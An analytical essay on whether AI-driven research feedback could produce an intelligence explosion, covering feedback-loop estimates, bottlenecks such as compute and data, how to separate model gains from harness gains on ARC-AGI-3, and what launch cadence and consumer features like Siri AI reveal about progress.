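Feedback outruns diminishing returns when each gain in capability adds more research effort than the next equal gain requires. In symbols, the condition is

q = r × u × k > 1.

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, u is the proportional increase in research effort from a model one ECI point better, and k is the number of ECI points gained when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one. Their product, q, is the strength of the feedback loop. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes a simpler version in which research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. Whether the speed-up can sustain itself then depends only on whether r is above 1, meaning that doubling the effort more than doubles the efficiency.

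Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because effort and efficiency have both been tripling, and estimate k at about 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. The condition then holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

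They estimate the actual figure at 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside the coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold uplift. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.6.

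A feedback loop with a strength q below 1 can still speed progress up a great deal. If q is one half, each point of progress from outside inputs leads to half a point more, which leads to another quarter, and so on, so the total approaches two. Once growth in this model is steady, the pace is 1/(1 − q) times what it would be without feedback.

| Strength of the loop (q) | Pace once growth has settled |
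|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times as fast |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Never settles |

A loop at half the critical strength would therefore produce a lasting doubling in the pace of progress, caused entirely by AI. Staff and computers would also have to keep growing at their old rates, and if their growth slowed, progress would slow too.

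The finding that the loop is too weak is fragile. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper cites, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their uplift, and because the calculation treats labour as the whole of research effort. If labour has an exponent of one half, four times the labour gives only twice the effort, or about 4.4% a point, which is below both thresholds. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

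The paper is dated 15 September, seven weeks before METR published its assessment, and its estimate does not seem to have been revised since. Cotra's tenfold uplift allows a crude update. If all of it arrived in the year when Anthropic's internal index rose by about 29 points, and those points are equivalent to Epoch's, the uplift was about 8% a point, even with labour counted as the whole of research effort. That figure is an average, so the uplift per point could have risen recently, and Cunningham and colleagues expect u to increase as models improve. GPT-5 added much more to research productivity over GPT-4 than GPT-2 did over GPT-1.

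### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra's most alarming conclusion comes from assuming that the uplift will keep rising. If researchers now do in about a month what used to take a year, and better models keep reducing that time, each generation of models arrives sooner and speeds up work on the next. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as writing that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

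A simple example, which is not Cotra's own model, shows how repeated doubling produces the speed. In the past year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its old pace. Suppose the pace doubles again after every further two years' worth. The next two years' worth would take twelve months, the two after that six months, then three, and the whole infinite series would take two years. Starting from the same measurement, if the pace instead stayed at double the old one, those two years would bring four years' worth of progress.

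Cotra makes the claim conditional on the acceleration compounding, and she calls the extrapolation "naive". She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic and hasn't seen the unredacted report. She calls her labour estimate very uncertain, and Mother Jones reports that she thinks the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes to a similar view. It calculates that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress down much. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.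 Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of it happening in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives what seems to me the most careful reading. He separates how soon AI will automate research from whether progress would then accelerate without more compute, and divides the feedback loop into three stages. METR's findings made him think that better models add much more research labour than he had believed. The findings only slightly changed his view of how far extra labour can make up for a lack of compute, and made him a bit more optimistic about how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should revise their view of that last stage more, since something must have made progress easier unless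 hiring or experiment compute also sped up. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* estimated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The estimate relied heavily on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Building a better model takes a long chain of research tasks, many of them much longer than that. In Anthropic's figures, Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

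This is good evidence that full automation was not close in September, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop. AI that always needs a person nearby can still make that person several times faster, and METR heard that most of Anthropic's speed-up came from this kind of help. If the loop had only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, as Naam estimates, the simple model above would eventually give a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.25 times, well below the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for Anthropic. A sudden jump in how useful AI is can briefly push the pace above its settled level, but if METR's figures are even roughly right, Naam's estimate looks too low for Anthropic.

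In his November response to METR, Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up but says that much of this was catching up with the leading companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the rest came from AI. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they also find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster, but this addresses only part of the argument, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running AI agents.

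OpenAI's November results also support Naam. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models improve, although many of its employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If heavy AI use were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI should have seen a bigger effect.

### What could hold the loop back

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would seriously limit Anthropic in the next twelve months. But in a passage Zvi quotes, METR warned that it was not confident, because new information had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks from the public report.

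**Experiment compute** is the limit that most directly threatens Cotra's calculation. In her formula, extra labour can always make up for missing compute, though at a worsening rate. But if each discovery needs some minimum amount of computation, faster researchers will eventually just wait longer for results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Attempts to measure how far labour can replace compute have been inconclusive. Davidson thinks Anthropic's speed-up counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster compute growth, but not against the view that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace.

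To test whether compute is the bottleneck, a company could randomly give some teams more AI labour and others more compute, then compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. If doubling compute alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, compute is the bottleneck. It would also suggest a compute bottleneck if AI made staff increasingly productive but useful discoveries did not increase.

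**Chips and power** limit the training of the final model as well as the experiments. If compute and algorithms contributed equally before the pace of progress doubled, growth in training compute still supplies a quarter of all progress, which would disappear at once if that growth stopped. The indirect loss could be larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best new ideas work only in ever bigger models, automated researchers could discover them but have no computer large enough to use them.

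A shortage of money or electricity could stop that growth. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* predicts a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a second loop that could ease the shortage, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. That loop depends on factories and power stations, so it should be slower than one that runs entirely in software. Compute would be limiting progress if training compute grew more slowly and gains from new algorithms shrank along with it. If those gains continued without an increase in training compute, Cotra's argument would be much stronger.

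**Data** could run short even with plenty of computers. Some researchers argue that most of what counts as algorithmic progress is really better data. Filtering the text that models first learn from may give only a one-time boost, but companies can keep making practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI can help make them. The signs of a shortage would be rising spending on data for each point of progress and gains that continue only in subjects where a computer can generate new problems and check the answers.

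**Work that is hard to verify** might leave AI very good at some parts of research while people still do the rest. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could end an acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times more efficient reduces the total compute by only 49.5%, and progress then depends on the other process. Similarly, a program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its speed. They call the result a growth spurt, in which the loop sustains itself for a while and then stops doing so.

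An acceleration could also continue but stay narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at coding, mathematics and algorithm design while most other work changes slowly. Naam expects superhuman AI in fields where a machine can check its own answers, but not everywhere. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's reply that AI research resembles the mathematics AI has suddenly become good at, because persistence turns up many easy discoveries. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that adding agents brings more repetition and waste. A growing gap between scores on gradable tests and success on real projects would suggest that verification limits progress. So would many AI-made speed improvements but no new training methods or model designs that researchers value.

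**Deliberate pauses** could slow progress even if the loop is strong enough to continue. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, and Lifland and colleagues explicitly assume in their forecast that it won't slow much. Pauses are easy to mistake for technical limits, since both leave a gap in the record of new models. But a company that pauses should have idle computers and untested ideas, so its pace should recover once it resumes. According to Zvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time (a measure of how badly they predict text) and suggested using it to help pace the frontier. If perplexity stopped falling during an announced pause and fell quickly afterwards, the pause would be the more likely cause of the stall. If it kept falling more slowly after training had fully resumed, a shortage of compute, data or ideas would be more likely.

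## Separating a better model from a better product

On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzle games. The model was the same both times, and most of the difference came from the software around it. Anyone who claims that AI progress is compounding should therefore say which part of the system got better.

### What can change in a product

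An AI product can improve because the company puts in a newly trained model or lets the old one use more inference compute. The company can also improve the harness, add tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, or change which of its models answers a given request. It can loosen or tighten the safeguards, cut the price, open the product to more people or redesign the interface.

Whether a change counts as a capability gain depends on the definition. The narrowest definition is what a model can do in a fixed harness on a fixed budget. A broader one is the capability of a system, which is what the model, the harness and the inference compute achieve together. Customers mostly care about what they can get done with the product they can buy, which is broader still.

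| What changes | Model capability | System capability | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Gain | Gain | Gain, once the company releases it |
| Inference compute | No change | Gain | Gain, if the customer can pay for it |
| Harness and tools | No change | Gain | Gain |
| Model behind the interface | No change | No change in the best system | Better or worse, depending on the choice |
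| Safeguards | No change | No change in the underlying ability | Allows or blocks some kinds of work |
| Price | No change | No change | Gain for anyone on a limited budget |
| Access | No change | No change | Gain for people who had been shut out |
| Design | No change | Usually no change | Saves time and makes abilities easier to find |

Customers often can't see these changes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer questions on some sensitive topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If Anthropic later shortened the list of topics, Fable would seem to improve on the ones removed without any new training. Staggered access can mislead people in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, so different people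 saw the same advance on different dates.

### One model, several products

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights, the numbers that are set during training. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Mythos also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

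A biologist who moved from Fable to Mythos might find Mythos far more useful, but she would learn nothing from the move about how fast AI is progressing. The June releases, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model, so the four names stand for two models, with one step of progress between them.

The model itself does seem to have improved. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 beats Fable 5 on most of its evaluations, and matches or exceeds it on agentic coding tests at about half the cost per task. But some of what customers noticed had other causes. Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the base price the same but cut the price of reusing information Claude has already processed by 75%. On its own, that cut would halve the cost of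 a task only if reuse had made up two-thirds of the bill. To credit a saving to the model, an analyst needs to know how many tokens each version used.

### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can first change the model while keeping the harness (the software around the model) and the inference compute budget fixed. Any improvement beyond the noise then comes from the model, at least in that harness. Next, the tester can keep the model and change the harness to measure how much the harness adds. Finally, the tester can compare the systems at equal cost, since a new model or harness may win only because it uses more computation.

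The first two tests need four scores, one for each model in each harness. Companies often publish only two, for the new model in the new harness and the old model in the old one. Those two scores don't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the harness. But if the new harness wouldn't lower either model's score, the new model can't have added more than the total gain.

One more test score can greatly narrow the estimate of how much of a gain came from the model. An outside tester can run the new model in a standard harness, or run the old model in the new harness if the company still sells that model and has released the harness. Until someone does this, it's fair to say that the system improved by the published amount and that the model's share of the improvement is unknown.

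### Astra and Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. People can solve every game, and the score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and summarise a conversation when it gets too long (compaction).

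These features matter a lot in a game that takes hundreds of moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters.

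ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 | 59.8 points |
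| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 | 35.9 points |

Astra's two famous scores differ in both effort setting and harness. It scored 62.7% at maximum effort without the adapter and 99.9% at high effort with it. When both harnesses run at maximum effort, the adapter adds 35.9 points.

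Comparing at equal cost is unusually easy here because the adapter gives better results for less money at every setting. The most expensive run with the adapter cost less than the cheapest run without it, and the worst score with the adapter was 34 points above the best score without it. The gain at the lowest setting is a little surprising, because with reasoning effort at "none" there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain presumably comes from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

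Small differences in the table mean little. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, which may be why Astra did worse at low effort than at none. ARC Prize's policy also caps each run at $10,000, and every run in the table cost more than that.

Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, is the natural way to measure how much the model itself improved. Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness. A comment under kibae's forum post *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an estimate from OpenAI's launch scorecard that Sol would score about 30% with the settings OpenAI used for Astra. With that estimate, there are maximum-effort scores for both models in both setups.

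| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The new model, Astra, scores about 55 points higher than Sol in the Standard harness and about 69 points higher with OpenAI's settings. Switching from the Standard harness to OpenAI's settings adds about 22 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Changing both the model and the harness adds about 91 points, and the model accounts for between 60% and 76% of that gain, depending on which harness is used for the comparison. The share varies because OpenAI's settings raise Astra's score by about 14 points more than Sol's. That extra gain requires both the new model and the new harness, so it can't be credited to either alone.

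This is good evidence that Astra is a much better model than Sol at these games, though it assumes that the Standard harness worked the same way in September as the official one did in July, which ARC Prize's descriptions suggest but don't prove. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% against 7.8%, mixes the two harnesses. TNW had also printed that comparison.

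Claude Opus 5 is harder to compare with Astra. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% in July, at high effort only, because the testing window was short. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort in the Standard harness, about 25 points higher. The gap is 33 points against Astra's 62.7% and 70 points against its 99.9%. The 25-point comparison is the fairest, though "high" may not mean the same amount of computation at both companies, and ARC Prize gives no cost for Opus 5's run that would allow a comparison at equal budgets.

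Opus 5 may also have had an advantage over OpenAI's models at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If Opus 5 could keep its reasoning between moves and Astra in the Standard harness could not, 25 points understates Astra's lead. What Opus 5 would score in an equivalent of the Provider Adapter is unknown.

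ARC Prize says it will label each result with its harness, but its summary table, *Results*, makes it easy to compare scores without accounting for the harness. In late November, the table listed GPT-6 at 99.95% and Opus 5 at 30.16% in the same column, with no column for the harness.

A gain can come from the model itself and still be narrow. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports on a check using Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt,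 who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated regression, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had made some broader gains.

Astra's scores on other tests also suggest a smaller improvement than its ARC-AGI-3 result does. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and Sol scored 30.3%, according to OpenAI figures reported by the software developer Simon Willison. On the ECI, Astra was close to the industry's trend line.

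### How much harnesses and inference compute add

Davidson and three colleagues studied gains of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They covered tools, better prompts, scaffolding (an older word for parts of the harness), choosing the best of several answers, and extra training on generated data. They compared these techniques by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Training compute has been growing roughly fivefold a year.

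Those estimates came from published results on older models, not new experiments. Developers have since trained many of the techniques into their models, which now reason at length and call tools without special prompting. Adding a technique to a model that already has it should help less, so the 2023 multiples don't apply to 2026 models.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are more recent and hold the model fixed. In OpenAI's July test on the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on compaction and kept the model's reasoning. Sol also used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

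Some harnesses add far more than memory. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Opus 5 reached 99.95% in its harness, where the model could write and run code, search a log of the game and check its results. This is a vendor's claim, and the figure may not come from the same games as ARC Prize's 30.16%. If it's roughly right, a model from July could, with the right tools, nearly match Astra's best score. ARC Prize doesn't allow such tools by default, and the people who set the human baseline didn't have a code interpreter either.

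A harness built for particular tasks may not help with others. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one designed around a small number of public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

More inference compute brings smaller gains after a certain point. In the Standard harness, Astra gained 21 points from low to medium effort and 16 from medium to high, but only 8 from high to maximum. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says this levelling off is typical. Going from high to maximum effort gained Opus 5 about 2 points on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, and nothing on the first version, where it was already near the top.

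More reasoning effort also doesn't necessarily cost more. Astra's cheapest run in each harness used maximum effort, perhaps because longer reasoning about each move meant fewer wasted moves. For comparisons at equal cost, the amount spent is a better guide than the effort setting.

Many published comparisons change both the model and the amount of computation. According to a late-2025 ARC Prize text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. A system from the company Poetiq, which used Gemini 3 Pro and repeatedly refined its answers, scored 54% at $30 a task. Poetiq's system cost almost 14 times as much and used a different model, so the two scores can't show how much of the gain came from refinement.

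Nearly all of these measurements come from puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 is especially sensitive to memory. The measurements show that a harness can matter as much as a new model, but they don't measure how much a harness helps with coding or research. Astra's time horizon is much longer with written reasoning and tools than without them, which suggests a large effect on other work too, but the two tests used different tasks.

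### A cheaper model without a new record

GPT-6.1 Sol is a clear example of a model that improves efficiency without advancing the frontier. OpenAI says the model, released in late September 2026, comes close to Astra's performance at about a fifth of the cost. ARC Prize's results support the performance claim.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 (best result, early September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
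| GPT-6.1 Sol (late September) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.37% |

Sol beat none of the earlier scores, so it would not appear on a chart of records. But all three tests are close to saturation, and a harder test might show a wider gap between the models.

The claim that GPT-6.1 Sol comes at "a fifth of the cost" of Astra may refer to the price per token, not the cost of a task. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the earlier GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. If GPT-6.1 Sol kept GPT-6 Sol's prices, each token would cost a fifth as much as Astra's, but a customer whose task took twice as many tokens on GPT-6.1 Sol would pay two-fifths as much.

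Even so, such gains can contribute to later progress. A research team with a fixed budget could run about five times as many agents on the cheaper model, or give each agent five times as many attempts. Whether that speeds up development of the next model depends on how useful the extra attempts are. Under the fixed-budget definition, the lower price is a capability gain because the same money buys a better model than it did a month earlier.

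### Is the split artificial?

OpenAI argues that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation and that tests should use the same settings as its products. Its models learn to solve problems with their earlier reasoning still available, so a harness that removes that reasoning tests them in conditions they weren't trained for. Users also never use a model without the software around it. These are good reasons to reject the idea that the Standard harness shows a model's true ability.

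ARC Prize keeps the minimal harness to treat all companies alike, and because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only that harness. Its co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

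Separating the model from the product gets harder when models build their own tools. In a separate test with a more advanced harness, Astra wrote small programs for individual games. In a maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. A practical rule is to hold the starting harness fixed, including any tools people supplied, and credit the model with whatever it builds during the run.

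How to split gains between the model and the product is therefore partly a choice, as the 14 shared points in the Astra example show, but the split is useful for forecasting. Turning on a memory setting gives a one-time jump, and people can often apply the same setting to older models and copy it for rival ones. A developer that keeps getting similar jumps from new models has better evidence that its training methods are improving. Harness gains can also compound if a better harness for research agents speeds up work on the next system, but a single jump from new settings doesn't show that this is happening.

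Which result to use also depends on the decision. A customer should look at how the whole system performs at the price she will pay. Someone checking whether a model is dangerous should test it in the strongest harness available, because other people may build one after release. Someone judging whether models are improving faster should rely most on comparisons that keep the harness fixed.

### Reading a launch announcement

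1. Find out whether the company trained a new model or released an existing one with different safeguards, access or prices.
2. Check that the old and new models ran in the same harness, with the same tools and on the same set of tasks.
3. Compare the reasoning effort and the total cost of each run, and not only the price per token.
4. Look for the old model's score in the new harness. If nobody has published it, treat the combined gain as an upper limit on what the model added.
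5. See whether the model also improved on tests that its developer could not have prepared for.
6. If the new product is cheaper but no better, count it as a gain in efficiency and leave the frontier where it was.

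## Reading the pace of launches and consumer features

A run of AI launches is good evidence that companies release models more often than they used to, but weak evidence that the models are improving faster. Ethan Mollick argues in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that both are happening. He bases the claim of faster improvement on tests of how much work models can do, rather than on the number of launches.

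### Seventeen leaders in 28 months

Epoch AI has counted how often the model with the highest ECI score changed. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Of these 17, the median model led for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the short leads in Epoch's chart could mean either that models now improve faster or that OpenAI's rivals were unusually far behind in 2023 and have since caught up. In the second case, a small improvement is enough to take first place.

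GPT-5 scored 150.00 on Epoch's index in August 2025, and the scores of the six leaders after it help to choose between these readings. These scores come from an earlier edition of the index than the September scores, so some differ slightly.

| New leader | Release date | ECI | Gain over the previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 | 2.95 |
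| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | 3.38 |

The six launches added 11.3 points in 37 weeks, or about 16 points a year, close to the pace since late 2024. The average gain per launch was 1.9 points, about the same as the typical error in a single score. One change of leader is therefore almost no evidence of progress, but the combined gain from six in a row is real progress.

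Four of the six new leaders replaced another OpenAI model, so the count mostly records one company updating its own products in small steps. Competition may still explain the small steps, because a company with close rivals loses customers if it saves its improvements for one big release a year.

Four of the six were also OpenAI's Pro versions, which it sells alongside standard models with the same number. Without them, the lead still changes six times (Claude Opus 4.7 leads for a week), but the total gain falls to 8.6 points, or about 12 a year. So the same number of launches can occur with either pace of improvement.

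Epoch treats any rise in the best score as a change of leader, even when the gap is well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 never led because GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day and scored 0.3 points higher. Epoch also refits the index from time to time, which can reorder models that are nearly level. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In the data behind Epoch's count, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points, so Fable isn't one of the 17, although it was ahead again by September.

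Which model ranks first can also depend on the index. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra on its index, just as Astra set a new record on Epoch's.

Version names are no better as a guide. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.9 points more than Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 scored only 0.8 more than Opus 4.6. Companies can give a large advance a small change in version number or a new brand name. OpenAI released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and most of the gains came with those models. GPT-5 was about 24 points above GPT-4 but only 2.9 above o3, so it could look like a small step to people already using o3. Epoch AI compared the numbered models and found dramatic benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

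It is more useful to count how many models have reached a fixed level of ability. According to One Useful Thing, 180 models are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, and 19 of them can run on a modern smartphone. This shows how widely an old level of ability has spread, but not how fast the best models are improving.

### Waiting for Siri

Consumer features can arrive years after the models that make them possible. Apple announced a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri, at its developers' conference in June 2024 and postponed it in early 2025. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* describes Siri AI, the version released in September 2026. It can hold a conversation and draw on a person's messages, emails and calendar, for example to find an address in a group chat.

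| Date | What Apple did | Who still had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Announced the new Siri | Everyone |
| Early 2025 | Postponed it | Everyone |
| Mid-2026 | Previewed iOS 27, the system that includes it | Most of the public |
| 14 September 2026 | Released it in English as a beta | Owners of older phones, people on the waitlist, speakers of other languages and users in the EU and China |
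| October 2026 (planned) | Support for five more languages | Speakers of the remaining languages, among others |
| No date given | Higher usage limits for a fee | Heavy users |

The limited ability of Apple's own models was one of several things that held the feature back. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models to train the ones behind Siri AI, which suggests that Apple couldn't reach the necessary quality alone. In early testing, Engadget found that the assistant could answer complex questions and carry out multi-step requests.

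Apple also had to integrate the assistant with other software. An assistant that searches someone's messages and calendar has to connect to many apps, and Apple built a new system, the System Orchestrator, to link its separate AI features. Hardware still limits who can use Siri AI, which needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. The most recent phones also run a stronger model on the device, which makes speech recognition more accurate.

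Cost explains the daily limits on features that run on Apple's servers. In these reports, Apple gave no safety reason for the long wait, but Holt (2026), in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*, notes that the company was still working out problems for users in the EU and China.

The title of MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) is fair if the new Siri is compared with the old one, but the launch is almost worthless as evidence about AI in general. The best ECI score rose from 130 to 167 between Apple's announcement and the release, while an iPhone owner who judged AI by Siri would have seen no progress for 27 months and then a sudden jump.

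"General availability" doesn't have a single date either. Siri AI took 27 months or hasn't arrived yet, depending on the endpoint. To test whether features now reach people faster, an analyst would have to measure the time between the same two stages for every feature, such as the first public demonstration and the day any paying customer in the home market could turn it on.

Falling costs can also produce a burst of new features without any advance at the frontier. Mollick reports that the cost of a correct answer on a set of very hard science questions fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a factor of 750. A company can then add an ability that was once too expensive to a free product, and it will be new to that product's users.

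### Models that companies hold back

Counting launches can understate progress when companies withhold finished models. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which the UK's AI Security Institute called the most capable model on individual cybersecurity tasks. It could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, it was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, or slightly worse. Anthropic had announced Mythos a few weeks earlier but was withholding it from the public, so a count of public launches would include only one of these two similar models.

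Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released that month, was about one point above the earlier trend for Claude models on the company's own index, while Mythos was almost six points above it. Someone who followed only product releases would have concluded that nothing unusual was happening at Anthropic.

The public got Claude Fable 5, with its extra safeguards, on 9 June, about two months after the Mythos announcement. Mollick mentions that government interventions also temporarily cut off access to both Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. These interruptions did not make either model less capable.

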